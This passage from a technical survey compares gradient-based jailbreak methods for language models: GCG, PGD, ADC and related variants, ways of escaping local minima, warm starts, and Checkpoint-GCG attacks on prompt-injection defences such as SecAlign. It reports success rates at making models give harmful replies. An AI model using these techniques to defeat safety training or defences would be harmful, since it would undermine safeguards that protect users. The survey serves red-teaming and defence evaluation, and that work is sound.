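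In the example, a low temperature would yield almost pure A or almost pure B, each with a loss near 4, so the search would no longer favor the even mixture. But when one token has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores usually have almost no effect, and the gradient provides little information about what to try next. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) therefore starts its variant, Soft-GCG, at a temperature of about 2 and lowers it to 0.1 or less during the search.

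In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out that a problem remains even at a low temperature, because it concentrates each sample but not the underlying probabilities. The scores can give A and B a 50% chance each even though every draw is almost entirely A or almost entirely B.

PEZ takes a different route. It keeps a free vector p for each position and, at every step, finds the nearest token embedding p′. It then computes the gradient at p′ but applies it to p:

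p ← p − γ · ∇loss(p′),

where γ is the step size. The loss always refers to real tokens, so the final rounding holds no surprises. The weakness is that the slope at p′ may be a poor guide to where p should go. In the example, the slope is −8 at A and 4 at C. With a step size of 0.05 and a start at A, p moves through −1, −0.6, −0.2, −0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The nearest tokens are A, A, C, A, C, C and A, and the search goes on alternating like this for ever. In the standard algorithm, which Akar reproduces, the answer is whichever token is nearest when the budget runs out.

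Neither method checks that a step helps before taking it. In *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, Wang, Wang and Shang (2025) regard this as a main reason such searches are unstable. They tested a method that, like PEZ, projects to the nearest tokens at every step. In trying to make the model output one random token, this method succeeded 80% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama 2, while GCG succeeded every time on both. They also object that GBDA minimises the average loss over many draws, although an attacker needs only one good prompt.

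Their own method keeps GBDA's scores and noise but accepts a change only if it gives a lower loss than other recent attempts. They tested this check on four text-classification tasks, where the search looks for a prompt that helps a small model classify correctly. Removing the check lowered accuracy from 88% to 75% on one task, from 84% to 68% on another and from 85% to 82% on a third. It raised accuracy from 72% to 74% on the fourth, where they suspect the stricter search overfitted its few training examples. Exact tests therefore seem to help relaxations, as they help GCG.

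### Gradient descent on the weights

Geisler and colleagues drop the noise and the scores and apply projected gradient descent (PGD) directly to the weights. A gradient step can make weights negative or change their sum, so PGD then moves to the nearest valid set of weights. It subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the remaining weights add up to 1. For example, (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0). This projection removes many tokens from the mixture entirely. For one prompt on a Falcon model, it narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

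A second projection limits how evenly the remaining tokens share the weight. It uses the Gini index, 1 − Σwᵥ², which is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. With a limit of 0.18, the projection moves the weights (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1). In the three-token example, the same limit rules out the even mixture of A and B. The best mixture still allowed is 90% C and 10% A, with a loss of 0.49, and it rounds to C, the best real token.

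This entropy constraint addresses the discretisation gap most directly, but the evidence that it helps is weak. On Vicuna, PGD reached an average loss of 0.085 without the constraint and 0.078 with it, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Geisler and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement over GBDA comes from the choice of relaxation. PGD also rounds the weights at every step, computes the exact loss of the resulting tokens and keeps the best sequence, so its result doesn't depend on where the search stops.

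Exponentiated gradient descent, which Biswas and colleagues applied to language models in 2025, needs no projection to keep the weights valid. In its standard form, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the gradient gᵥ and then rescales:

wᵥ ← wᵥ · exp(−η gᵥ) / Σₖ wₖ · exp(−η gₖ),

where η is the step size. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), gradients of (1, −1) and a step size of 1, the new weights are about (0.12, 0.88). The weights stay positive and always add up to 1. They can become tiny but never reach zero, so the method produces concentrated mixtures without ever fully settling on a token.

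### Tightening the constraint as the search succeeds

A constraint that is strict from the start makes the continuous problem nearly as hard as the discrete one, and a loose constraint leaves a large gap at the end. Adaptive dense-to-sparse optimisation (ADC), by Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, ties the strictness to how well the search is doing. After each step, it keeps only the S largest weights at each position, where

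S = exp(number of target tokens the model predicts wrongly).

When eleven target tokens are wrong, S is about 60,000, which is more than Llama 2's whole vocabulary, so it imposes no constraint. With five wrong, each position may mix 148 tokens. With one wrong, S is 2.7, so in a 20-token suffix 14 positions keep three tokens and 6 keep two. When every target token is right, S is 1 and each position can keep only one token.

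The constraint can also loosen. Suppose the target in the three-token example is a single token. The mixture of A and B predicts it correctly, so ADC forces a choice between them. The target's probability then drops to 2%, so the prediction is probably wrong, and S goes back up to 2.7. At C the probability is 37%, which may be enough to make the target the most likely token, in which case the search can stay there.

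Hu and colleagues compared this adaptive rule with fixed limits on Llama 2. The adaptive rule had a success rate of 96%, compared with 29% for always keeping one token, 62% for two and 0% for three. On Vicuna, a fixed limit of two or three worked almost as well as the adaptive rule, so the choice of rule matters most on models that are hard to attack.

ADC also updates the token weights directly, whereas GBDA computes them from scores. When weights come from scores through a softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to that token's weight. A weight of 0.0001 makes the update ten thousand times smaller, so a token whose weight has fallen that low can hardly recover. In ADC, even a weight that has just been set to zero can grow at the next step. Exponentiated gradient descent partly avoids this problem because its multiplying factor doesn't shrink with the weight, but a weight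 of exactly zero would stay at zero.

Momentum mattered even more than the sparsity rule. ADC's default setting keeps 99% of the accumulated movement from one step to the next. Without momentum, success on Llama 2 fell from 96% to 4%. Hu and colleagues argue that the sparsity constraint makes the gradient at any one point unreliable, so the search needs the accumulated movement to find a direction.

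### Operation counts behind the speed claims

Relaxations need only a few passes through the model per step, whereas GCG tests hundreds of candidates. But relaxations need many more steps. Hu and colleagues ran ADC from 16 starting points for up to 5,000 steps each. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass for the mixture and another forward pass for the rounded tokens. They also tested ADC+, which uses 8 starting points and, if it has not succeeded, runs GCG for 100 steps from its best result.

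| Search | Passes, if a backward pass counts as one | Passes, if it counts as two |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | 257,000 | 257,500 |
| ADC | 240,000 | 320,000 |
| ADC+ | 171,400 | 211,500 |

The paper lists 2.57 million passes for GCG, but its statement that ADC uses 93% of GCG's budget is correct only if the figure is 257,000. Counting a backward pass as equal to one forward pass is reasonable because an attack needs gradients for the input but not for the model's weights. By this count, ADC saves at most 7% of GCG's operations and ADC+ saves at most a third. The larger gain was in the success rate on harmful requests to Llama 2, which rose from 54% with GCG to 96% with either version of ADC. Because successful runs stop early, the average time also fell, from 20.6 minutes to 11.1 for ADC and 8.2 for ADC+.

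Geisler and colleagues claim a bigger saving, with PGD reaching the same results as GCG up to ten times as fast. PGD attacked 25 prompts at once, and they divided the total time by 25, so "60 seconds" per prompt means 25 minutes for the whole batch. In 60 seconds by this measure, PGD made about 1,700 steps, or 5,100 passes, and GCG made 18 steps with 256 candidates each, or about 4,600 passes. The two methods therefore made passes at similar rates, so this way of reporting time does not by itself explain PGD's advantage.

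At that point, however, PGD had succeeded on 87% of the requests to Vicuna and GCG on 83%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 prompts. The tenfold figure is the best case for reaching a given target probability. PGD also benefited from a search over 128 settings that used 50 of the test prompts.

Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG achieves a 33-fold speedup over GCG and a higher success rate. This speedup is far larger than the counts for ADC and PGD would suggest, and lowering the temperature is unlikely to explain it alone. Geisler and colleagues also tried 128 settings of a temperature schedule for GBDA, which still reached only 40% in 60 seconds.

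### Why the rankings seem to conflict

The newer relaxations, PGD and ADC, are much better than the older GBDA and PEZ, but without further changes they had no general advantage over GCG, let alone a tenfold one. In *Claudini*, GBDA and PEZ had average losses of about 11 over five models, while on the same budget PGD averaged 4.4, ADC 4.5 and GCG 4.4. GBDA and PEZ are also the only relaxations that Ben-Tov and Sharif report on. This mostly explains why relaxations came near the bottom of their benchmark, while v82, the best optimiser from the random-target run in *Claudini*, is a relaxation.

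The average hides large differences between models. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC's loss was 0.27 and GCG's was 1.78, but on Llama 2, ADC's was 6.63 and GCG's was 4.15. Hu and colleagues' results hint at the same weakness. ADC made Llama 2 produce an exact harmful string 33% of the time, compared with 41% for GCG, even though ADC was far better at getting harmful replies of any wording.

The agent that designed v82 started from ADC and made two changes. It scaled gradients in the style of LSGM, which reduces the part of the gradient that flows through each block's residual branch. It also summed the losses from the different starting points instead of averaging them. With averaging, using fewer starting points makes the steps larger, so the number of starting points and the step size are hard to tune separately. Summing removes this link, but for a fixed number of starting points it only changes the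 step size.

The lowest training losses on Qwen-2.5-7B suggest which change mattered:

| Design | Tuned variants | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| ADC with summed losses | 3 | 9.11 |
| PGD with gradient scaling | 0 | 8.66 |
| Exponentiated gradient descent with restarts | 2 | 3.61 |
| ADC with gradient scaling | 7 | 0.54 |
| ADC with both changes (v82) | 46 | 0.12 |

Gradient scaling made the biggest difference, but seemingly only when combined with ADC. However, the agent tried the PGD version only once and never tuned it, so that comparison is weak. The last improvement, from 0.54 to 0.12, may be due as much to the 46 rounds of tuning as to the summed losses. A close relative with the same design, v63, runs 6 starting points instead of ADC's 16, so each gets more than twice as many steps on the same budget. It also scales the gradient much more mildly than LSGM did in GCG, keeping 85% of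 the affected part instead of half.

A second agent, running the model Kimi K2.6, found the same combination of ADC and gradient scaling and did about equally well on new targets. Both agents had access to the same library of published methods, so the second result is not quite an independent discovery, but it makes it less likely that the first was luck.

Even with these changes, ADC still performed poorly on Llama 2, where v82's loss of 4.49 was slightly worse than plain GCG's. Hu and colleagues observed that ADC converges slowly once the loss is low, because its large steps never shrink, and this may be part of the cause. In their exact-string test on Llama 2, ADC+, which finishes the search with GCG, succeeded 75% of the time, more than twice as often as ADC alone. Finishing with GCG might also help v82.

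## Local minima and ways of leaving them

A search that keeps the best of many tested replacements often stops making progress while the loss is still high. The usual explanation is that it has reached a local minimum, a token sequence that no permitted move improves although a better sequence exists elsewhere. Whether a sequence is a local minimum depends on which moves the search may make. The smallest example has two positions and two tokens, a and b:

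| Sequence | Loss |
|---|---|
| aa | 1 |
| ab | 2 |
| ba | 2 |
| bb | 0 |

Changing either token of aa by itself raises the loss from 1 to 2, so a search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements never leaves aa. If the search can change both tokens at once, it reaches bb in one move, so aa is not a local minimum for that search.

Larger moves remove local minima, but there are far too many such moves to test. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 640,000 single-token replacements and about 1.9 × 10¹¹ two-token replacements (190 pairs of positions times 32,000² pairs of tokens). At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B on an A100 GPU, testing all the single-token replacements for one suffix would take about three hours, and testing all the two-token replacements would take about 110 years.

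### Local minima and stalls

A search can also stall, meaning that an improving replacement exists but the search has not tested it. Suppose that one replacement in 100,000 would lower the loss. The suffix then has about six improving replacements, but a search that tests 512 random replacements per step needs almost 200 steps on average to find one. The loss could stay flat for much of a 500-step run even if the search never reaches a local minimum.

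Choosing candidates by gradient can make a stall permanent. If a search keeps its current suffix until it finds a better one, the gradient stays the same, and so does GCG's shortlist of 5,120 replacements. After 50 steps at the same suffix, the search has tested over 99% of the shortlist. If none of those replacements helps, further steps can't find an improvement, even though more than 99% of all single-token replacements remain untested.

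A flat loss curve looks the same in both cases, and some searches only need more time. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, tracked the loss on one harmful request to Llama 2. GCG took about 2,000 steps to converge, so a standard 500-step run would have stopped before it converged. Some of Ben-Tov and Sharif's published loss curves flatten for another reason. Their beam-search methods build the suffix token by token and stop when it is complete, often with more than 90% of the computing budget unused.

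Telling a local minimum from a stall requires testing every single-token replacement at the point where the search stopped. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues did part of this by trying the whole vocabulary at four suffix positions for each of 20 requests. They used the losses to check the gradient's ranking of replacements, but the same data could also show how many replacements lower the loss.

Other evidence about the shape of the loss is indirect. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that random search on Gemma-7B did worse with suffixes longer than 25 tokens, even though a longer suffix gives the search more freedom. They attribute this to a complex loss landscape. But each run had only 1,000 iterations, and a longer suffix leaves fewer tries for each position, so slow progress could also explain the result.

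*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that larger models have more complex landscapes. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. These models also differ in training, and the experiment did not measure their landscapes. Skapars and colleagues found that the search did about equally well on two GPT-2 models, one 18 times the size of the other.

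### Escape methods on an equal budget

The random-target comparison in *Claudini* includes several GCG variants that might help a stuck search. The losses below are averaged over five models, but the automatic tuning used only Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Search | Addition to GCG | Average loss | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Momentum | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG | Merges several replacements | 3.88 | 3.20 |
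| GCG | None | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| SM-GCG | Spatial momentum | 5.71 | 4.24 |
| T-GCG | Simulated annealing | 9.95 | Not reported |
| Faster-GCG | Distance penalty, no repeated tests | 10.83 | Not reported |

### Accepting a worse suffix

GCG can already leave a local minimum, because it moves to the best candidate it has just tested, even if the current suffix is better. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit in its update rule. From aa it moves to ab or ba, and from either of those it can reach bb. The program can store the best suffix found so far, so moving to a worse one loses only time.

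This is not enough to cross a wider barrier. Suppose there are three positions, and aaa has a loss of 1, any sequence with one b has a loss of 2, any sequence with two b's has a loss of 3, and bbb has a loss of 0. GCG moves from aaa to, say, baa. The best neighbour of baa is aaa, so the search goes back and repeats the same two moves. If it is not allowed to test a sequence twice, it has to continue from baa to bba or bab, and from there it finds bbb.

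Faster-GCG bans repeated tests, and its success rate on Llama 2 fell sharply without the ban. Plain GCG repeats few of its tests, so it would probably gain less from a ban. Even with the ban, Faster-GCG did very poorly on random targets.

A search can also keep a buffer of good suffixes. QCG, a gradient-free method in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, keeps the 128 best suffixes found so far while it tests random single replacements. In the two-token example, a buffer of three would hold aa, ab and ba, and the search could reach bb from either of the last two. But with 20 tokens, the 128 best suffixes may be near copies of one another, which would keep the search in one small region. QCG ranked below RAL, the best gradient-free method in that benchmark, but the two differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of the buffer.

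### Momentum

MAC ranks replacements by a running average m of the gradients instead of the latest gradient g:

m ← μm + (1 − μ)g,

where μ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a token's score, where negative means a predicted drop in loss, is −3 in the running average and +2 in the new gradient. With μ = 0.6 the combined score is −1, so the token may still make the shortlist although the latest gradient counts against it.

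Momentum can therefore end a stall by putting different replacements on the shortlist. If a search accepts only improvements, though, momentum cannot get it out of a true local minimum, because every single-token replacement there is worse. GCG moves even when the replacement is worse, so momentum can still influence where it goes next.

*Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) introduced MAC, which adds momentum to GCG. The paper tested each value of the momentum coefficient μ in five runs, with μ = 0 equivalent to plain GCG. The attack was most effective at μ = 0.6 and less effective at higher values. When Jia and colleagues ran both methods on 50 requests to Llama 2, MAC succeeded on 56% and GCG on 54%, a difference of one request.

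Ben-Tov and Sharif combined MAC's momentum with the search settings of PAL, the leading method in their benchmark. The new method's mean rank was 3.26, against 3.49 for PAL. In their second benchmark, on embedding models, it was 2.27 against 2.94. Neither difference is statistically significant.

*Claudini* reports more favourable results. MAC had a lower loss than GCG on four of the five models and kept its lead after both methods were tuned. All these comparisons favour momentum, so it probably helps GCG a little. SM-GCG is less reliable. It beat GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but on Gemma-7B its loss was 12.62, compared with 5.04 for GCG.

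### Replacing several tokens at once

Jia and colleagues' method also tests a few larger moves. It first tests single replacements, as GCG does, and takes the seven best. It then builds merged suffixes from these, the first with only the best replacement, the second with the best two, and so on up to all seven. If two replacements change the same position, the one merged later is kept. The search tests the merged suffixes and moves to the one with the lowest loss. These extra tests add only about 1% to the computation in a step with 512 tests.

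In the two-token example, merging ab and ba gives bb, so the method escapes the local minimum immediately. But it only combines replacements that look good individually. Suppose there were four more tokens, each of which gave a loss of 1.5 when it replaced either a in aa. They would provide eight single replacements that look better than ab and ba, so none of the best seven would contain a b, and merging them could not produce bb. The 1.9 × 10¹¹ double replacements could include many good pairs whose members look poor when tested alone.

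In an ablation on 50 requests to Llama 2, merging raised GCG's success rate from 54% to 72%, or nine more requests, and reduced the average number of steps from 510 to 418. On the one request that took GCG about 2,000 steps, merging seven replacements cut the number to about 400. Part of the gain may therefore come from making several ordinary improvements in one step, which speeds up the search even when there is no local minimum to escape.

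MC-GCG, the version of this step in *Claudini*, clearly outperformed GCG with the published settings (3.88 against 4.43). After tuning, it led by only 0.06, because better settings for plain GCG had closed nearly all of the gap.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing accepts worse solutions at random, often at first and less often as a parameter called the temperature falls. Tan and colleagues added a version of it to GCG and called the result T-GCG. It picks the next suffix from the tested candidates with a probability proportional to

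exp(−d/T),

where d is the difference between a candidate's loss and the lowest loss in the group. The temperature T is a small fraction of the current loss, so it falls as the attack succeeds. A second temperature adds randomness to the shortlist and shrinks by 4% per step.

At the lower of the two settings they tried, T is 0.5% of the loss. A candidate whose loss is higher than the best candidate's by that amount is 37% as likely to be chosen as the best, while one whose loss is higher by 5% has almost no chance. The search can therefore choose among candidates with nearly equal losses, but it cannot cross a substantial loss barrier. In the three-position example, it would almost always return from baa to aaa.

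A higher temperature creates a different problem, because bad candidates greatly outnumber good ones. If a step tests 100 candidates and each of the other 99 is only 5% as likely to be chosen as the best one, the step still chooses one of those 99 about five times out of six.

| Search on Llama-3.2-1B | Replies without a stock refusal | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% | 39.9% |
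| T-GCG, T = 0.5% of the loss | 73.6% | 37.8% |
| T-GCG, T = 1% of the loss | 66.9% | 31.8% |

Tan and colleagues averaged these rates over ten runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points. The lower temperature produced somewhat fewer refusals but no more harmful replies, and the higher one did worse on both measures. On random targets, T-GCG had a higher loss than GCG on all five models in *Claudini*. So far there is little sign that annealing improves GCG, though better temperature settings might help.

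### Short runs and selective continuation

Another option is to abandon a stuck search and start again. Xiao and colleagues split a budget of 500 updates, giving ten runs 30 updates each and then the four most promising another 50 each. The final suffix therefore had at most 80 updates. They optimised suffixes on 20 requests at once and tested them on 200. On Llama 2, the success rate was 78.7%, compared with 43.7% for a single run of 500 updates.

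The method also selects suffixes differently, giving extra weight to the requests with the highest losses. Using this rule only to choose which runs to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only to choose the final suffix gave 65.2%. No experiment tested the short runs with ordinary selection at both stages, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from running several searches.

Xiao and colleagues varied the number of starting runs within the same 500 updates. Averaged over seven other models, the suffixes generally worked better with several runs than with one, and ten was often the best number. The results warrant caution, however. The new method took 195 minutes and GCG took 471, which is odd if both made 500 updates of the same kind. A note in the appendix also describes the standard deviations in one table as placeholders.

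### Perturbation after stagnation

The AI agents in *Claudini* turned to ways of escaping local minima when further tuning stopped helping. The researchers regard these as the main source of new ideas in the agents' work. One design counts the steps since each run last improved and, after a set number, replaces some of that run's tokens at random. A refined version restores the run's best state so far before making the random changes. Another design copies the best of several parallel runs over the worst.

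All these designs build on ADC, the continuous relaxation behind v82. The table gives the lowest training loss for each on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Design | Tuned variants | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| v82, without perturbation | 46 | 0.12 |
| Perturb runs that stop improving | 21 | 0.37 |
| Restore the best state, then perturb | 5 | 0.90 |
| Copy the best run over the worst | 0 | 1.57 |

A loss of 0.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 89% per target token, and a loss of 0.37 to 69%. So the agents' most original ideas did not produce their best result. But the comparison is not a clean ablation, because v82 had more than twice as many tuned variants as any of the others, and the designs may differ in other settings.

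Perturbation may also help ADC less, because ADC runs several searches in parallel and its heavy momentum could carry it through shallow minima.

In separate runs on another task, agents added iterated local search, an established technique in other kinds of optimisation. The search randomly changes a few tokens of its best suffix, improves the result for a while, and repeats. One of the strongest methods from those runs used this technique, but it also merged replacements and changed its settings over time, so the random changes may not be the only reason it succeeded.

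### How much local minima explain

Much of GCG's shortfall seems to come from an inefficient search rather than a lack of ways to leave local minima. On random targets, momentum and merging, which are designed to leave local minima, each lowered GCG's average loss by a little under 0.6, while tuning its ordinary settings lowered it by about 1.2. The agents' best relaxation achieved much lower losses on most models without any perturbation.

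The escape mechanisms are crude, so their modest gains do not prove that local minima are rare. If leaving a local minimum requires changing two particular tokens together, random perturbation is very unlikely to make that change. The role of local minima is especially unclear on Llama 2, where the lowest average loss any method in *Claudini* reached was 3.05. The comparison does not show whether the searches were at local minima, had stalled or needed more time.

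The size of the neighbourhood gives some reason to doubt that a stalled search has reached a local minimum, which must be at least as good as all 640,000 of its neighbours. If each neighbour independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being better, only about one suffix in 600 would be a local minimum. If the chance were 1 in 1,000,000, about half would be. Real neighbours are not independent, and a search that has already lowered the loss a long way may have very few improvements left, so finding out which figure is closer requires a measurement. Testing every single-token replacement in the best suffix from each of 20 failed GCG runs would take less than three days on one A100.

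## How the starting point decides success

Whether a search gets stuck depends partly on where it begins. GCG usually starts from twenty exclamation marks, though some experiments use random tokens. Both are cold starts, meaning they carry nothing over from an earlier attack. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, ran GCG on 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 and varied only the starting point. With 16 tests per step instead of the usual 512, GCG succeeded on 50% of the requests when it started from exclamation marks and 22% when it started from random tokens. On Vicuna, which is easier to attack, the rates were 98% and 96%.

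### Variation between runs

Two runs from the same start can also produce very different results, because GCG randomly samples the candidates it tests. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured this on a harmless task called feature visualisation, which searches for a short text that activates a chosen feature. A feature is a direction in the model's hidden states that responds to a particular kind of text. They ran GCG from six starting prompts on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. On average, the best starting prompt was a text written by a language model and the worst was a string of random tokens.

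They then ran GCG three times from each of these two prompts on 50 features, chosen to favour hard ones. The model-written prompt did better in 62% of the comparisons. If each feature counts as one comparison, that is 31 out of 50, and two equally good starts would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The experiment also used only one prompt of each kind, so it is weak evidence about model-written starts in general. It shows more clearly that results vary between runs from the same prompt. In the median case, the best and worst of these runs differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation on a large collection of ordinary text.

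Pandya and colleagues' comparison of guided and random proposals supports the same conclusion, because both searches in each pair began from the same random suffix but often ended with very different losses. If the two searches varied equally and independently, the spread of those differences implies that a single run's final loss has a standard deviation of about 5.9. A difference of one standard deviation changes the target's probability by a factor of about 365. Pandya and colleagues recommend testing defences with random starts instead of a single fixed one.

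### What restarts can and cannot do

If luck decides whether a run succeeds, the simplest remedy is to run the search again. With a 10% chance of success per independent run, all of 20 runs fail with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. But a measured success rate of 10% is an average over cases, and the value of restarts depends on how the chances are spread:

| How the 10% average arises | One run | 20 runs |
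|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 10% chance | 10% | 88% |
| Half the cases have a 20% chance, half have none | 10% | 49% |
| One case in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, success does not depend on luck. Some of the failing cases may have no successful suffix, and others may have one that the search can reach only from very few starts. If one random start in 1,000 leads to a solution, a set of 20 runs will find it only about 2% of the time.

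Hofer and colleagues' agent tests fall between the extremes. If every case had been equally hard, four runs with random proposals would have succeeded at least once in 80% of the cases, but they did so in 67%. For the gradient-guided search, the expected figure was 68% and the actual figure was 50%. Some cases were evidently much harder than others, so further restarts would have brought diminishing returns.

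The search can solve hard cases with a warm start, which uses the suffix from an earlier or easier solution as the starting point. That suffix may lie in a region that random starts almost never reach.

### Suffixes from easier requests

Some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. When Jia and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2, the loss fell quickly for a request about fraud and slowly for one about pornography. Their easy-to-hard initialisation finds a suffix for an easy request, then starts the search for every other request from that suffix. In a test on one request, they compared this start with four others, each made from a different punctuation mark. The search converged at different speeds from the four punctuation starts, and faster from the easy request's suffix than from any of them.

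Xu and colleagues report results for Jia and colleagues' full method, I-GCG, from a warm start and from a fixed suffix. They made the warm start by optimising a suffix for 1,000 steps on a request about shoplifting. From there, I-GCG succeeded on every request to Llama 2 and Mistral within 500 steps. From the fixed suffix, it succeeded on 68% of the requests to Llama 2 and 80% of those to Mistral, even with up to 1,000 steps for each. Spread over 50 requests, the preparation adds only 20 steps to each, so extra steps do not explain the warm start's advantage. However, the two sets of runs come from separate experiments, and other settings may have differed too. Xu and colleagues' own method, TAO-Attack, depended less on the start, succeeding on 100% of requests to Llama 2 from the warm start and 92% from the fixed one.

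A borrowed suffix helps less against a hardened model. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of Llama-3-8B defended with SecAlign, using 500 GCG steps for each of 50 prompt-injection cases. GCG succeeded on three cases (6%) whether it started from exclamation marks or random tokens, and on eight (16%) when it started from a suffix that had already worked on another case.

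An attacker can also write the start by hand. AutoDAN, for example, refines a handwritten jailbreak with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 26% of the requests to Llama 2, against 54% for GCG. Since the two methods also search differently, these figures do not isolate the effect of the start. Yang and colleagues tried a simple handwritten start with GCG itself, filling the suffix with copies of the target word. With this start, GCG solved 6% of the cases, no more than with exclamation marks, even though copying the target had worked extremely well on random targets. An undefended model readily repeats text from its prompt, whereas SecAlign trains the model to ignore any request in a document to do so.

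### Choosing a start for each request

Jia and colleagues use the same warm start for every request. LeVi and colleagues' method, Compliance Refusal Initialization (CRI), prepares several and picks one for each request. In its largest version, it runs GCG on 25 training requests and keeps the 25 resulting suffixes. For a new request, it computes the loss with each suffix and starts from the one with the lowest loss. Smaller versions optimise one suffix for each group of five similar requests, or a single suffix for all 25.

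The method takes its name from directions in the model's hidden states. The refusal direction is the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. A compliance direction is the average change an attack makes to the hidden states. LeVi and colleagues found that GCG moved the hidden states in much the same direction throughout a run. The directions after 100 and 500 steps had a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. They infer that a good start has already moved the prompt some way in this direction. CRI uses the first loss as a proxy for this when it chooses a start, rather than measuring the direction itself.

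For Llama 2, the proxy works well. LeVi and colleagues tried 18 starts on each request and ranked them by first loss and by the number of steps to success. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.74. The table gives the results for GCG with 16 tests per step:

| Start on Llama 2 | Success rate | Median steps to success |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 22% | 340 |
| Exclamation marks | 50% | 185 |
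| One of the 25 suffixes, chosen at random | 78% | 122 |
| The best of the 25 by first loss | 100% | 2 |
| The best of five group suffixes by first loss | 98% | 3 |
| A single suffix for all requests | 58% | 197 |

Starting from a random suffix in the set raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, and choosing the suffix by first loss raised it to 100%. Starting from the single shared suffix was not much better than starting from exclamation marks, probably because that suffix was a poor attack to begin with. It worked on almost none of the requests that LeVi and colleagues set aside to test it.

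Preparing the 25 suffixes takes up to 12,500 steps, or 200,000 tests at 16 tests per step. That is fewer than the 256,000 tests in one ordinary GCG run, so CRI adds little computation per request if the attacker has many requests. But the prepared suffixes give the search a great deal of information. The training and test requests come from the same category of one benchmark, and the median search took two steps, so an existing suffix often needed hardly any further search. The 100% success rate therefore reflects how well suffixes transfer between similar requests as well as how well GCG searches. The evaluation also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

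The start mattered much less when LeVi and colleagues optimised free vectors instead of tokens. The search succeeded on every request from every start, and a warm start only made it faster, cutting the median from about 14 steps to 2 or 3. This suggests that the start matters when optimising tokens largely because the search is restricted to real tokens.

### Weakening the model first

Functional homotopy, the method Wang and colleagues propose, finds an easier version of the problem by changing the model instead of the request. In mathematics, a homotopy is a continuous change from one function to another. Tokens cannot change continuously, but the model's weights can. The method has two stages:

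1. Keep the starting suffix fixed and fine-tune the model until it gives the harmful reply, saving a copy of the weights after each update.
2. Attack the weakest copy first. Use the resulting suffix as the start for the next-weakest copy, and continue back to the original model.

Neighbouring copies differ by a single update, so a suffix that works on one should need only small changes to work on the next. A small example shows how this can avoid a local minimum. Suppose that the suffix has two positions, the tokens are a and b, and the search accepts only single replacements that lower the loss:

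| Suffix | Weakest copy | Intermediate copy | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ab | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| ba | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original model, a search from aa is stuck, because either replacement raises the loss from 2 to 3. On the intermediate copy, it can move from aa to ab and then to bb, which also has a loss of 0 on the original. The weakest copy alone would not help, because aa already works on it, so the search would stay at aa and still be stuck when it returned to the original model.

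Wang and colleagues report that the method improves success rates by 20% to 30% over existing attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3. It needs no information beyond the weights, which any white-box attacker has, but it takes more computation because the attacker must fine-tune the model, store the copies and attack them in turn.

### Following a defence's own training

Developers who fine-tune a model to resist attacks often create such a series as a by-product, because they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The earliest are almost as easy to attack as the undefended model, and the last is the finished defence. Yang and colleagues' Checkpoint-GCG uses the unchanged GCG algorithm throughout. It attacks the undefended model first, starting from a suffix of twenty exclamation marks, and then attacks each checkpoint in turn, starting from the suffix passed on by the previous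 search. Each search ends when the suffix works, after 1,000 steps, or when the best loss has not changed for 250 steps. If no suffix has worked, the search passes on the one with the lowest loss.

They tested Checkpoint-GCG on models defended with SecAlign and with StruQ, an earlier defence of the same kind. The injected instruction told the model to print one fixed word, and the search could change a 20-token suffix after it. The table gives the success rates against SecAlign on 50 cases. In the middle column, plain GCG could take as many steps on each case as Checkpoint-GCG had used.

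| Defended model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, same step limit | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Against StruQ, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases. Yang and colleagues also tested the SecAlign version of Llama 3 with 20 different injected instructions, each with its own target. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% of these, while plain GCG succeeded on 15% with the same step limit.

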